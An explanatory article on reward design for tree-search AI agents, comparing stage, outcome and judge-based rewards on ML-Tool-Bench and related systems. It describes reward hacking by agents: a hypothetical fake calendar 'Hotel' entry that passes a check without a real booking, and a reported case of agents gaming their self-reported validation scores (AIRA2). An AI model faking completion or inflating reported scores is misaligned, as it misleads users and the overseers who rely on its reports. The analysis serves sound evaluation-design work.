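# Stage rewards in Monte Carlo tree search for AI agents: design, incentives and gaming by partial completion

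## How tree search uses reward, and why designers pay for stages

Monte Carlo tree search (MCTS) is a planning method that grows a tree of possible action sequences, tries some of them out, and spends more effort where past results were better. Researchers first built it to play Go. *Monte Carlo Tree Search*, a review by Świechowski, Godlewski and colleagues (2021), traces it to two 2006 papers and credits it with raising Go programs from the level of an average amateur to that of an advanced one. Developers now use it to steer AI agents, which are language models that act by calling tools such as a web search, a calendar or a function that cleans a table of data.

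The search uses a number, the reward, to measure how well a sequence of actions went. Designers can give the reward once, when the agent finishes the task, or in stages, as it completes parts of the task. Stage rewards guide the search early on, but they also let an agent collect reward for a task it never finishes.

### Tools, trajectories and the tree

A tool-calling agent works in a loop. The model reads the task and everything that has happened so far, writes a tool call, and gets back an observation, such as a list of flights or an error message. *ML-Tool-Bench* (Chittepu, Addanki and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of data-science tasks for such agents, puts a realistic job at 20 or more calls in a row.

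A trajectory is the sequence of actions and observations from the start of the task to a given point. An agent without search produces only one trajectory, so a bad call stays in the record for every later call. Tree search lets an agent return to an earlier point and try a different action. *Language Agent Tree Search Unifies Reasoning, Acting, and Planning in Language Models* (Zhou, Yan and colleagues, 2023) defines each node of the tree as the user's request plus all actions and observations so far. Each node is therefore a partial trajectory, the root is the request alone, and the branches below a node are different ways to continue from it.

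LATS returns to an earlier node by pasting the old text back into the model's input. This is easy when the text holds the whole state of the task, but it does not work after a tool call with lasting effects, such as sending an email. *HyperMCTS* (Xiao, Moudhgalya and colleagues, 2026) therefore targets settings where its tree-search agent can replay or simulate an earlier history.

### One round of the search

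Each round of tree search has four phases: selection, expansion, simulation and backup. *Reasoning with Language Model is Planning with World Model* (Hao, Gu and colleagues, 2023) describes them for language models, and the HyperMCTS agent of 2026 follows the same cycle.

Selection starts at the root and moves down one level at a time until it reaches a node with no children. At each level the search takes the child with the highest score under a rule known as UCT (upper confidence bounds applied to trees):

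UCT(s) = V(s) + w · √( ln N(p) / N(s) )

Here V(s) is the average reward from visits to child s, N(s) is the number of those visits, N(p) is the number of visits to its parent p, and w is a weight that the designer sets. The first term favours children with high average rewards, and the second favours children that the search has rarely visited. A child with no visits gets an infinite score, so the search tries each child at least once.

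The rule comes from Kocsis and Szepesvári's *Bandit based Monte-Carlo Planning*, one of the two 2006 papers. They treated the choice at every node as a gambler's choice among slot machines with unknown payouts, where playing only the best machine so far risks missing a better one. The right w depends on the size of the rewards. In their proof, they multiply the exploration term by the length of the task because longer paths can have a larger total reward.

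To illustrate the trade-off, suppose a node has had 10 visits, 7 through child A with an average reward of 0.6 and 3 through child B with an average of 0.4. With w = 1, A scores 0.6 + 0.57 = 1.17 and B scores 0.4 + 0.88 = 1.28, so the search chooses B despite its lower average. With w = 0.5, A scores 0.89 and B scores 0.84, so the search chooses A.

Expansion comes next. The model proposes several possible next actions from the node that selection reached, and the search adds a child for each.

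Simulation continues from a new child node to find an outcome. In a board game this takes very little computation, because a computer can play random moves to the end. For an agent, every further step needs a model call and usually a tool run. Hao and colleagues avoid the tool runs by having the language model predict what each action would do. Xiao and colleagues complete the trajectory with real feedback from the environment. Chittepu and colleagues found that simulating even three to five further steps cost too much across their experiments, so they stop at the new node and use its immediate reward.

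Backup then takes the reward r and updates the value of every node on the path back up to the root. The usual update is a running mean:

V = ( V_old · (N − 1) + r ) / N

N already includes the current visit. Continuing the example with w = 1, suppose the visit to B brings a reward of 1. B's count rises from 3 to 4 and its value becomes (0.4 × 3 + 1) / 4 = 0.55. The parent's value was 0.54 over 10 visits and becomes (0.54 × 10 + 1) / 11 = 0.58. With so few visits, this one reward decides where the next model call goes. In the next round B scores 1.32 against 1.19 for A, so the search returns to B. If the reward had been 0, B's value would have dropped to 0.30 and its score to 1.07, and the search would have chosen A.

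When the search budget runs out, the system has to choose a final trajectory. Hao and colleagues list three ways to do this: follow the highest-valued action at each step down from the root, take the path from the round with the highest reward, or take the most visited leaf. They found that taking the highest-reward path often worked best, and Xiao and colleagues also return the highest-scoring trajectory they have evaluated. An error in the reward therefore pulls the search towards the wrong branch and also affects which trajectory the user gets.

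### Why a reward at the end gives so little guidance

An outcome reward depends only on the end product of the task. *Graph Reasoning Paradigm* (2026) writes the reward of a whole trajectory as R = r(s_T), where s_T is the final state. This is appealing because it rewards only what the user wants.

When only finishing the whole task earns a reward, few attempts earn one. As a hypothetical example, suppose a task has ten stages and an attempt gets through each with probability 0.7, independently of the others. The chance of getting through all ten is 0.7¹⁰, or about 0.028, so about one attempt in 35 earns a reward. A search that ran 50 complete attempts would still have a 24% chance of earning no reward at all.

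Until the first reward arrives, V is zero at every node. The first term of the UCT rule is then the same for all children, so the rule picks the child with the fewest visits and the search spreads evenly. An attempt that fails at stage nine receives the same zero as one that fails at stage one, so the eight stages it completed don't affect where the search goes next. A deep tree is too large to search evenly. With three candidate actions per step, the first five levels hold 363 nodes, and a task of 20 steps has about 3.5 billion possible endings. If the search also skips simulation, as in ML-Tool-Bench, no outcome reward can appear until the tree includes a node that delivers the end product.

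This is the problem of sparse reward, which Świechowski and colleagues name among the reasons why plain MCTS can do badly. Go, where the method comes from, also gives a reward only at the end, but nearly every game ends in a win for one player, so almost every simulated game carries some information about the moves that led to it. By contrast, most attempts at a long tool-use task end with the same uninformative reward of zero.

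Kocsis and Szepesvári proved that the chance of UCT picking the wrong first action shrinks to zero as the number of rounds grows, for any task of fixed length with bounded rewards, including sparse ones. In their experiments on random game trees with rewards only at the end, the number of rounds UCT needed grew roughly as B^(D/2), where B is the number of actions per step and D is the depth. For B = 3 and D = 20, that formula gives about 59,000 rounds. The game trees had two opposing players, so the figure does not apply directly to an agent working alone. But a search that needs a model call for every expansion will usually stop far earlier, so the proof offers little help in practice.

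### Paying for stages, and what can go wrong

A stage reward is given for completing one defined intermediate part of the task. A program or judge, called the stage check, decides whether that part is complete. If each stage again has a 0.7 chance of success, 70% of attempts now earn the first reward, 49% the second and 17% the fifth, and an average attempt earns about 2.3 of the ten rewards before its first failure. Branch values start to differ after a handful of visits, and the search can distinguish a trajectory that failed late from one that failed at once.

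Stage rewards are closely related to the process reward, which *Graph Reasoning Paradigm* defines as a sum of rewards over every step. Stage rewards are coarser, and an agent may make several tool calls between one reward and the next. Hao and colleagues used a similar idea in 2023 for Blocksworld, a puzzle about stacking blocks in a given order, where part of the reward grew with the number of goal conditions that the current arrangement met. Their search solved 64% of the problems on average, while the same kind of model reasoning in a single pass solved almost none. It is unclear how much of that gain came from the partial rewards, because the method also added the search itself and the model's predictions of each next state.

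When stages earn rewards, the search maximises the total reward, which can be high even if the task isn't done. For example, an agent might have to arrange a work trip, with one point for each of three stages: booking the flight, reserving the hotel and emailing the itinerary to the traveller. To check the hotel stage, a program looks in the traveller's calendar for an entry containing the word "hotel".

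In one trajectory, the agent books the flight, reserves a real room and enters it in the calendar, but runs out of steps before sending the traveller an itinerary. It earns two points. In another, the agent books the flight, types "Hotel" into the calendar without reserving anything, and emails an itinerary. This trajectory earns three points even though it leaves the traveller without a room.

Running out of steps and faking the calendar entry are both cases of partial completion, in which a trajectory ends with some stages rewarded but the task unfinished, or with checks passed but the work they were meant to verify not done. Only the fake entry is also reward hacking, which means getting high measured reward in a way that defeats the reward's purpose. Running out of steps is an ordinary failure, and two out of three is a fair score for it. Its danger is milder, because the search may only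 favor a safe two points over a riskier route to finishing the task. Potential-based shaping is a partial remedy. It adds reward equal to the change in a score assigned to each state, and is designed to leave the best policy unchanged.

*Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and Krasheninnikov, 2022) defines reward hacking as optimising an imperfect proxy in a way that leads to poor performance on the true reward. It calls a proxy unhackable if raising the proxy's expected total can never lower the expected true total. This condition is so strict that, if the agent may adopt any randomised policy, a proxy and a true reward can satisfy it only when one of them is constant. Non-trivial unhackable pairs do exist when the set of possible policies is finite, so whether a proxy can be hacked depends on the policies available to the agent as well as on the rewards.

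*Correlated Proxies* (2024) defines reward hacking differently, as what happens when a policy optimised for the proxy earns less true reward than a base policy, meaning some ordinary way of behaving used as a reference. For the trip, the base policy could be the same agent without any search. If that agent usually reserves a real room, a search that returns the fake entry does worse and so counts as reward hacking. This definition has a practical advantage, because a designer can run both agents and compare the results.

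Travel-planning results from Xiao and colleagues show that partial scores can be high even when few plans are fully correct. The benchmark gives each plan a composite score for the requirements it meets and separately records whether it meets all of them. An agent built on the model Qwen3.6-27B, without tree search, averaged 74.2% on the composite score, but only 10.4% of its plans were fully correct. One plan scored 93.8% but failed because it scheduled the same attraction twice. The two measures also rank methods differently. Of the eight methods tested with that model, the one with the second-highest composite score (82.6%) ranked fifth on fully correct plans (20.4%). LATS had a lower composite score (80.7%) but more fully correct plans (24.2%). The composite score is an evaluation measure, and a search need not use it as its reward. A search that did would sometimes pick the less finished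 plan, even if nobody was trying to cheat.

### Selecting a flawed trajectory and training a model to produce one

Reinforcement learning also uses rewards, but for a different purpose. According to the survey *When LLM Meets Tree Search* (Wei, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), rewards in training change the model's parameters and so its later behaviour on other tasks, while rewards in search guide the work on one problem and leave the model unchanged. An earlier and longer survey, *Unifying Tree Search Algorithm and Reward Design for LLM Reasoning* (Wei, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), adds that the search feedback is discarded once the task is complete.

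The search returned the trip with the fake hotel entry because the model generated several continuations, some honest and some not, and the search kept one that scored well. The model has not learned to fake hotel entries, and it will generate the same mix next time. If the designer repairs the check and runs the search again, the problem is gone. If the designer had used the same points to train the model, fake entries would have become more likely on every future trip, and repairing the check would not undo that.

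Selection alone can still do a lot of harm, because a larger search has more chances to find a gap in a check. Suppose 2% of trajectories would exploit such a gap (another invented figure). The chance that at least one of 50 independent trajectories does so is 64%. If the exploit earns a top score, picking the highest-reward trajectory may well give the user one that cheated the check.

A fixed model's behaviour can also change within a single search. Chittepu and colleagues send the model a written explanation whenever a stage fails, and later proposals can respond to it. Search and training do not always stay separate, either. Both surveys describe systems that turn successful search trajectories into training data, which can turn a flaw in the search reward into a lasting flaw in the model.

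Chittepu and colleagues built MCTS-Shaped, a search for ML-Tool-Bench that rewards ten stages of a data-science task, from loading the training data to writing a file of predictions. The search rewards each stage at most once on any path from the root (the once-per-trajectory rule), although another branch can earn the same reward again. It rewards a stage only if the path has already completed all the earlier stages (the order gate).

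## Choosing between outcome rewards, model judgments, stage rewards and subtasks

A designer can guide a tree search by using stage rewards, rewarding only the end product, having a language model grade each partial trajectory, or splitting the task into subtasks and searching each one separately. Chittepu and colleagues compared these four approaches on ML-Tool-Bench, using the same tasks, tools and two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and GPT-4.1-mini. Their results favour stage rewards and subtasks, although the evidence is weaker than it appears from the headline figures.

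### The tasks and the tools

The 15 tasks come from Kaggle, a website where data scientists compete to make the most accurate predictions, and all of them use tables of data. In eight tasks the agent predicts a category, such as whether a bank customer will leave, and in seven it predicts a number, such as a taxi fare. The agent has 61 tools for loading, cleaning and transforming data, fitting models and making predictions. It can't write its own programs, so it has to chain these tools together to produce a file of predictions.

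Many of the tools produce objects that a language model can't read in full, such as a table with thousands of rows, so the agent names each object and uses the name in later calls. Each node of the search tree stores only what its own tool call produced, and a new call can use anything stored on the path from the root. If one branch ruins a table, the other branches still have the intact version, so the search can return to an earlier node without undoing anything.

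Kaggle hides the correct answers for its test data, so Chittepu and colleagues sampled 10,000 rows from each competition's training data and held back 20% of them as a test set. They scored the agent's predictions with the competition's official measure and looked up the percentile where that score would have placed on Kaggle's public leaderboard. A percentile of 60 means the agent did better than about 60% of the entries. They ran each method ten times per task and model, and defined its consistency as the share of runs that gave a valid trajectory.

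### The five methods

ReAct, the baseline, is an agent without search. The model alternates between writing down its reasoning and calling a tool.

LATS, the tree search by Zhou and colleagues, uses a model's judgment as its reward. After each new step, a language model reads all the messages on the path, writes a short critique and scores the progress. The original version also favours actions the model proposes repeatedly. Chittepu and colleagues dropped that part because their agents usually proposed a few distinct actions each time.

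MCTS-Outcome rewards a node only if it has trained a model or produced a valid submission file. This is slightly more generous than a pure outcome reward, because a trained model is still a step or two away from a file of predictions.

In MCTS-Shaped, a program checks each of the ten stages by inspecting the stored objects and the tool logs.

Hierarchical MCTS turns nearly the same stages into separate searches. The first search looks for ways to load the training data, and each node that succeeds becomes a starting point for the next search. Every search collects all the solutions it can find up to a maximum depth, because the first solution to one subtask may be a poor basis for the next. Stages earn no reward; a node either solves its subtask or doesn't. The agent also sees only the tools that the current subtask needs, which Chittepu and colleagues call tool masking. During modelling,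 it chooses among roughly ten tools instead of 61. A coding agent assigned the tools to subtasks, and one of the researchers corrected its mistakes.

### What the experiment found

The table gives medians across the 15 tasks. The costs come from a separate comparison on five of those tasks, with ten runs each.

| Method | GPT-4o consistency | GPT-4o percentile | GPT-4.1-mini consistency | GPT-4.1-mini percentile | Cost of 50 runs, GPT-4.1-mini |
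|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReAct | 0.6 | 0.58 | 0.3 | 0 | $7.08 |
| LATS | 0.6 | 7.17 | 0.2 | 0 | $75.02 |
| MCTS-Outcome | 0.6 | 7.12 | 0.1 | 0 | $12.86 |
| MCTS-Shaped | 0.8 | 9.36 | 0.7 | 14.43 | $18.59 |
| Hierarchical MCTS | 0.7 | 17.10 | 0.8 | 16.32 | $22.42 |

Failed runs appear to count as 0 in the percentiles, because a method's median percentile for a task is 0 wherever fewer than half of its runs were valid. The median therefore reflects both how often a method finishes and how good its predictions are when it does. On Spaceship Titanic, a practice competition, Hierarchical MCTS with GPT-4.1-mini finished only two runs in ten and got a median of 0, although one of its successful runs reached the 63rd percentile.

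MCTS-Outcome and MCTS-Shaped are the closest pair for judging stage rewards, since both search a single tree with all 61 tools. The difference is large with GPT-4.1-mini: counting from the published results for each task, MCTS-Shaped was more consistent on 12 tasks, less consistent on two and equal on one. With GPT-4o, it was more consistent on seven, less consistent on six and equal on two, and the median percentiles were only about two points apart. Without any search, GPT-4o finished twice as many runs as GPT-4.1-mini, which suggests that stage rewards help most when a model would otherwise rarely reach the end.

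One failed run of MCTS-Outcome looks like an example of the sparse-reward problem. The agent kept calling the file-reading tool without naming the file, and after 18 tool calls it still had no data.

The two methods also send different feedback to the model. MCTS-Shaped has more checks, so it has more failures to explain. In one of its runs, the feedback listed the three columns that still held categories instead of numbers, and the agent converted them in its next call. At a similar point in an MCTS-Outcome run, the agent received only a message that modelling was still in progress. Chittepu and colleagues did not test the stage rewards without these hints, so some of the gain may come from the hints.

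MCTS-Shaped did badly on the two tasks with more than two categories. On Forest Cover, which asks for the type of trees on a plot of land, it had no valid runs with either model. ReAct with GPT-4o had six valid runs out of ten, and LATS had nine. A stage check that wrongly rejects good work on such tasks would cause this, because the order gate then withholds every later stage reward. But MCTS-Outcome also failed every GPT-4o run on Forest Cover, so the stages may not be the cause.

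### Why the model's scores misled LATS

Chittepu and colleagues blame the poor results of LATS on inconsistent scoring, and illustrate this with part of a failed run on Spaceship Titanic. The judge gave the agent a 4 for an attempt to fit a model that failed because the target column, which the model was supposed to predict, had missing values. It gave a 5 when the agent removed the faulty rows and a 6 when the agent separated the inputs from the target. It gave another 6 when the agent then fitted a working model, which had a cross-validation score of about 0.795 (the average result over several rounds of training on part of the data and predicting the rest).

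Fitting the model was the most important step in the run, but it added nothing to the score. The search moved on to other branches, and none of them solved the task.

The written critiques help explain the flat score. After the model was working, the judge still mentioned early syntax errors and the problem with missing values, although the agent had fixed both, and it listed the remaining steps. The single score covered past mistakes, present progress and future work, so a branch that had made fewer mistakes but achieved less could easily score just as high.

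Averaging makes this worse. If the four scores came from the only visits below the point where the fitting call failed, that node would have a value of 5.25. A branch that only prepared data and scored 6 at each step would have a higher value.

In a successful LATS run on the same task, the score rose from 6 to 7 when the agent fitted a model, a step that had not raised the score in the other run. The score then stayed at 7 while the agent evaluated the model and made the predictions.

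It is less clear that stage rewards would have saved the failed run. MCTS-Outcome would have immediately rewarded the node that contained the fitted model. MCTS-Shaped might have given it no reward, because the judge's notes list feature engineering (turning the raw columns into useful inputs) as unfinished, and the order gate withholds the modelling reward until feature engineering is complete.

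We can't tell from two traces how often a judge makes such errors. A direct test would be to have the judge score the same node many times and compare the spread of its scores with the gaps between good and bad branches. The results also depend on the model, since with GPT-4o, LATS matched MCTS-Outcome on both measures. A newer model may well judge more consistently.

LATS is also expensive, because it calls the judge at every node and sends it the whole history each time. It cost about four times as much as MCTS-Shaped. Dividing the cost by the number of valid runs on the same five tasks gives about $6.80 per valid trajectory for LATS, $0.62 for MCTS-Shaped, $0.66 for Hierarchical MCTS and $0.51 for ReAct. (This calculation is not in the paper, and it assumes that the costs and the consistency figures describe the same runs.) ReAct is the cheapest by this measure, so if a program can check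 whether a submission is valid, repeating ReAct until it produces one is a strong alternative on some tasks. However, ReAct had no valid runs on the taxi-fare task.

### How much of the gain comes from subtasks

Hierarchical MCTS has the best median percentile with both models, but it divides the task and also hides most of the tools. Chittepu and colleagues tested the effect of hiding tools by running Hierarchical MCTS on five tasks with all 61 tools visible throughout. Median consistency fell from 0.8 to 0.3, and the median percentile fell from 21.10 to 0. On the same tasks, also with every tool visible, MCTS-Shaped had a median consistency of 0.7 and a median percentile of 16.99.

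They conclude that masking and subtasks are both critical. The test supports the claim about masking. Without masking, dividing the task into subtasks did no better than ReAct on consistency, so there is little sign that the division helps by itself. Nobody has tried MCTS-Shaped with masking, which would be easy to add because the stage checks already show how far each trajectory has got. That experiment would show whether separate searches have any advantage over stage rewards with fewer visible tools.

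Subtasks create a different incentive, because rewards don't accumulate over a half-finished trajectory. If one subtask has no solution, the search stops and reports that it found none. This prevents an unfinished trajectory from passing as a good result, but a faked subtask that passes a weak check would still go forward to the next search.

The subtask searches may also leave more room to try alternatives. In the successful Spaceship Titanic runs that Chittepu and colleagues describe, Hierarchical MCTS made 80 tool calls and compared several kinds of model, including random forests and CatBoost. MCTS-Shaped made 23 calls, fitted one model and reached the 33rd percentile. It gives the agent little reason to do more, because the modelling stage is rewarded only once on a path. But ReAct and LATS also fitted just one model, so this rule can't be the whole explanation.

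### How far to trust the numbers

Results from ten runs per task are noisy. If a method's true consistency is 0.5, the standard error is about 0.16, so scores of 0.7 and 0.8 on a single task are practically the same. Chittepu and colleagues ran some combinations of task, method and model twice, once for the main results and once for the masking test, and the results differ noticeably. On a task about poisonous mushrooms, MCTS-Shaped with GPT-4.1-mini finished all ten runs in one set and six in the other. Hierarchical MCTS went from six to three, which lowered its median percentile from 16 to 0. The medians across 15 tasks are steadier, but the gap between MCTS-Shaped and Hierarchical MCTS is too small to be a safe basis for choosing between them.

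The internal test set is another weak point. On a task to predict the tempo of songs in beats per minute, MCTS-Shaped with GPT-4.1-mini reached percentile 100, level with the top of the leaderboard. Chittepu and colleagues then repeated six of the tasks with Kaggle's original data and submitted the predictions to Kaggle. On song tempo, MCTS-Shaped fell to percentile 5.03, and Hierarchical MCTS fell from 100 to 0.19. A likely reason is that the internal test set has only about 2,000 rows. If most entries on a leaderboard have nearly the same score, a slightly easier test set can move a result past thousands of them.

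The drop was smaller on most of the other tasks. MCTS-Shaped fell from 62 to 42 on Spaceship Titanic and from 22 to 9 on California house prices, and barely changed on the two banking tasks. Across all six tasks, MCTS-Shaped had a median consistency of 0.7 and a median percentile of 18.32, Hierarchical MCTS had 0.65 and 20.80, and the other three methods had a median percentile of 0. So the ranking of the methods held up in the check, but the percentiles from the internal test set are a poor guide to how good the predictions were.

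Validity is also a weak test of an outcome, and an outcome reward is only as reliable as the test it uses. The MCTS-Outcome run that the paper presents as successful produced a submission that had the wrong number of rows, because the agent had filtered out part of the test data, and that scored at percentile 0.

ReAct-Code, a simpler agent that writes a complete program and revises it up to ten times after seeing the results, also beat every planner on those six tasks, with the highest percentile on each. Its median consistency was 0.9 and its median percentile was 32.51. Chittepu and colleagues call this result expected because ReAct-Code's programs can use any method, unlike the tool-calling agents. They add that the models may have seen solutions to these competitions in training. The comparison of search signals therefore applies to agents restricted to a fixed set of tools, perhaps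 for safety or control, and doesn't show that such agents are the best way to do data science.

GPT-4.1-mini and GPT-4o were already old when the current version of the paper appeared. Its $5,000 budget was too small to test the frontier models it names, GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5. If the pattern across the two older models continues, a stronger model would gain less from stage rewards on these tasks, and stage rewards might help it only on longer tasks.

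The biggest gap for a designer who wants to copy MCTS-Shaped is that no experiment removes its rules one at a time. The results cover the whole package of stages, checks, written feedback and two rules (the once-per-trajectory rule and the order gate), so they don't show what either rule contributes.

### Validation scores and blended rewards

Most recent tree-search agents for machine learning avoid the choice between stage rewards and outcome rewards by making each node a complete program that loads the data, trains a model and writes predictions. The search runs the program, scores its predictions on validation data (examples kept out of training) and uses that score as the reward. Nearly every program that runs without crashing gets a score, so rewards are no longer sparse, but a single node can take hours to evaluate.

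Toledo, Hambardzumyan and colleagues (2025), in *AI Research Agents for Machine Learning*, built agents of this kind in a framework called AIRA-dojo and tested them on 22 Kaggle competitions from MLE-bench, a benchmark that awards medals according to leaderboard position. Their best agent used MCTS and raised the share of attempts that won a medal from 39.6% to 47.7%. Most of the gain came from better instructions for drafting, fixing and improving programs. A greedy search that always worked on the best program so far won medals in 45.5% of attempts with the new instructions, and MCTS did no better than greedy search with the old ones.

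A validation score can also mislead a search. Toledo and colleagues found that the validation score kept rising during a run while performance on the test data levelled off. The search had often found a better program than the one it returned, and choosing the final program by its test score instead would have raised the share of attempts that won medals by 9 to 13 percentage points.

*AIRA2* (Hambardzumyan, Baldwin and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up by many of the same researchers, attributes part of this gap to agents gaming the scores they reported for themselves. Bugs and lucky data splits also inflated scores. In the new system, a separate process, rather than the agent, scores each program on examples whose answers the agent can't see. The system then chooses which program to return using another set of examples that the search didn't use. Results kept improving for 72 hours with this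 arrangement, and Hambardzumyan and colleagues concluded that the earlier decline came from noisy evaluation more than from real overfitting. Hidden answers and a separate set of examples for the final choice would be just as useful in a search that rewards stages.

A designer can also adjust the score to reward speed. *MARS* (Chen, Dalvi Mishra and colleagues, 2026) rescales the validation score to a range of 0 to 1 and multiplies it by (t/L)^w, where t is the program's running time, L is the time limit and w is −0.07. A program that takes one hour then earns about 10% more than one with the same score that takes four. With this reward, 19.5% of the programs the search explored improved on the best so far, compared with 16.1% when speed didn't count. With a stronger penalty of w = −0.15, the search began to favor trivial programs that ran fast.

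MARS won medals in 56.0% of runs across all 75 MLE-bench competitions, compared with 37.8% for an AIRA-dojo agent using the same model. The two systems also differ in memory and code organisation, so the reward explains only part of that difference. Progress on this benchmark has been quick in general; *ScienceFlow* (2026) reports 16.9% for AIDE, an early tree-search agent, using o1-preview.

Liang, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *I-MCTS*, combine a model's judgment with a measured score. A language model first estimates how well a program will do, and the real validation score gradually replaces the estimate:

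Q = α · s_model + (1 − α) · s_actual, with α = γ / (n + γ)

Here n is the number of visits to the node and γ is a constant set to 0.2. The estimate has all the weight before the first visit, about 17% after one visit and 4% after five.

This blend helped most when the search was short. Across six datasets, it raised the average score from 61.9 to 64.7 with five complete attempts each, but only from 66.2 to 66.8 with ten. A model's guess is useful while there is little other evidence, and Liang and colleagues limit the damage from a bad guess by reducing its weight as the search continues. LATS doesn't reduce the weight of its judge's scores, so they guide the search to the end.

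### Matching the signal to the task

How often the agent finishes without help is a good guide to which signal it needs. Chen and colleagues report that 98.7% of MARS runs with Gemini 3 Pro Preview ended in a valid submission. A reward for loading the data would add almost no information to that search, while a validation score separates good programs from bad ones. GPT-4.1-mini with 61 tools and an outcome reward typically finished one run in ten, so a reward for getting further is informative in that case.

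Stage rewards and outcome rewards can be combined. MCTS-Shaped makes the reward for the modelling stage proportional to the cross-validation score, so the earlier rewards guide the agent towards a working model and the modelling reward favours a better one.

Stage rewards and subtasks both require a program that can detect progress. There may be no such program for a written report or a travel plan, and a model's judgment may be the only signal available before the end. Based on the LATS traces, it may be better to ask the judge narrow questions about the current state, such as whether a fitted model exists, than to ask for one grade for the whole history. The judge would then act as a stage check, though no one has tested this on ML-Tool-Bench.

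The choice between stage rewards and subtasks depends on what should happen when the agent gets stuck. Subtasks need a fixed order and a list of tools for each part, and they return nothing if one part fails. With stage rewards, a single search can continue wherever it still has options, but its highest-ranked trajectory may be unfinished. In the failed MCTS-Shaped run that Chittepu and colleagues publish, the most promising trajectory had passed six of the ten stages by loading, combining, cleaning and converting the data and splitting it again, but it had never fitted a model.

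## Defining the stages and checking that they were done

Each stage in MCTS-Shaped has a condition that a program can test, such as a table having no missing values. Good work usually meets the condition, but some useless actions do too, and the search can't distinguish them. The exact condition therefore matters more than the name of the stage.

### The ten stages of MCTS-Shaped

Chittepu and colleagues follow the usual order of work on a Kaggle task. The agent starts with a training table that includes the answers and a test table without them. It combines the two to clean and convert them in the same way. It then separates them, fits a model to the training rows and predicts the answers for the test rows.

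| | Stage | Condition for the reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Load the training data | The training table is in memory |
| 2 | Load the test data | The test table is in memory |
| 3 | Combine the data | One table holds the rows of both |
| 4 | Clean the data | The combined table has no missing values |
| 5 | Engineer features | Every column is numeric, and the number of columns has not grown too much |
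| 6 | Split the data | The training and test rows are in separate tables again |
| 7 | Prepare the training data | The inputs are separate from the target |
| 8 | Prepare the test data | The test inputs are ready for a model to use |
| 9 | Fit a model | A fitted model exists |
| 10 | Create the submission | A table of predictions for the test data exists |

Hierarchical MCTS uses the same conditions, so a weak one affects both methods.

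The stages don't cover everything the agent has to do. In Spaceship Titanic, the agent predicts which passengers an accident sent to another dimension. The instructions also require it to try several models, report how well they fit, save the best one and save the predictions as a file. The first three have no stage. The tenth stage ends when the agent has a table of predictions in memory, and saving the table takes another tool call. The agent can therefore earn all ten rewards without doing any of these four things.

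### How the program checks a stage

The program inspects the stored objects, such as tables and fitted models, and the log of tool calls. The agent chooses its own names for objects, so the program uses the log to match each name to the call that produced it. The combined table, for example, is "combined_df" in one published run and "combined_data" in another.

Tools change the stored objects in different ways. The tool that reads a file adds an object, a model-fitting tool reads a table and adds a model, and a summary tool adds nothing. A tool that changes a column's type replaces the table with a new version under the same name. A check therefore has to find the newest version of a table, because a later call may have introduced an error that earlier versions didn't have.

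When a stage is unfinished, the program gives the agent specific written feedback. For data cleaning, it reports the missing values. For feature engineering, it lists the columns that still hold categories or warns that the table now has too many columns. If a tool call fails, the agent gets an error message and the tool's documentation. Chittepu and colleagues call this feedback crucial for consistently producing valid trajectories.

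In the failed MCTS-Shaped run on Spaceship Titanic, the agent deleted three category columns (the passenger's identifier, name and cabin) just before it received the feedback about the remaining three (home planet, suspended animation and destination). Once the agent had converted those three to integers, the program confirmed that feature engineering was complete because every column was now numeric.

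The feedback also reveals what the program measures. Deleting the last three columns would have met the condition too. The agent had used the deletion tool one call earlier, but this time it converted the columns, which kept the information.

The program's message included the number of distinct values in each column, and these counts suggest how the agent had passed the cleaning stage. The suspended-animation column should hold only yes or no, but it had three values. The ship was heading for three planets, but the destination column had four values. The extra value in each of these columns is probably a placeholder for missing entries, a standard technique that keeps every row.

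The feedback on the submission stage was less helpful. In the successful MCTS-Shaped run, the agent fitted a model and then evaluated it. The program responded that the agent had not created a submission table and told it to check the arguments of its tool call. But the agent hadn't tried to create one yet, so the message treated a sensible intermediate step as a failed attempt. The agent made its predictions in the next call.

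### Checking a state, an event or a judgment

A designer can use a state check or an event check to test whether a stage was done. A state check tests a property of the stored objects, such as whether any missing values remain. An event check searches the log for a particular tool call that ended without an error.

State checks let the agent choose its own method. This is useful when there are many good ways to do a job, but it also means the checks accept destructive methods. For example, a check that a table has no missing values passes whether the agent filled them in sensibly or deleted every column that contained one.

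Event checks are stricter about which method the agent uses. ML-Tool-Bench has a special tool for combining the training and test tables and a general tool for joining any two tables. An event check that looks for the special tool would reject an agent that used the general one. The strictness is justified here because the special tool adds columns that record where each row came from, and the tool that later splits the table depends on them.

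An event check can pass an agent that ran the right tool on the wrong input. In the published successful runs of ReAct, LATS, MCTS-Outcome and MCTS-Shaped, the agent called the evaluation tool on the same rows it had used to fit the model. Models usually do better on rows they have already seen, so the result is weak evidence of how well they will predict new ones. In the LATS run, accuracy was about 81% on the training rows, compared with about 79% in cross-validation. If a designer added an evaluation stage and checked only that the tool had run, all four runs would pass.

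Events also stay in the log even if the agent later undoes the work. Suppose the agent cleans the data and then adds a column that copies a value from the previous row. The first row has no previous row, so the table has a missing value again. An event check would still count the cleaning as complete. A state check would find the problem, but only if the program ran it again after the agent added the column.

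The third option is to have a language model judge the stage. A judge can assess things that are hard to define in a program. In the successful LATS run, the judge noted that the agent had built useful features from the cabin numbers and the passengers' spending, whereas the MCTS-Shaped program only checks that the columns are numeric and that there aren't too many of them. After the agent had fitted a model, the judge also noted that the agent still had to save its predictions, which no MCTS-Shaped stage covers.

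Because the LATS judge is costly and inconsistent, it makes sense to use a program wherever the condition has an exact definition. A designer could then call the judge only for trajectories that pass the program's check, for example to ask whether the agent threw away useful columns. It may also help to show the judge a summary of the data before and after the stage instead of the agent's own messages. Otherwise the judge might credit the agent for work it described but never did.

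### How finely to divide the task

Eight of the ten stages need only one successful tool call each, while cleaning and feature engineering usually take several. Feature engineering is by far the broadest stage, with 30 of the 61 tools available for it, compared with six for loading data and ten for modelling. An agent can therefore earn two rewards for reading two files but only one for getting through the hardest part of the data preparation.

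A designer could divide feature engineering into smaller stages, such as extracting information from text columns, converting categories to numbers and removing columns that don't help. This would give the search more guidance in the middle of the task. But each new stage needs its own check, which may have gaps, and commits the agent to one way of working. Some tables have no text columns, for example, so the first stage wouldn't apply to them.

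Looking at where runs get stuck can show whether finer stages would help. The published failed ReAct run stopped during feature engineering after 12 tool calls. The agent tried to extract the deck from each cabin number with a custom function, but the tool received the function as plain text and returned an error. The agent then called the tool again without a function. A finer stage wouldn't have fixed this, although a working example in the error message might have. The failed Hierarchical MCTS run got stuck after 55 calls at stage seven, which separates the inputs from the target. That stage is already a single call, so it can't be divided further.

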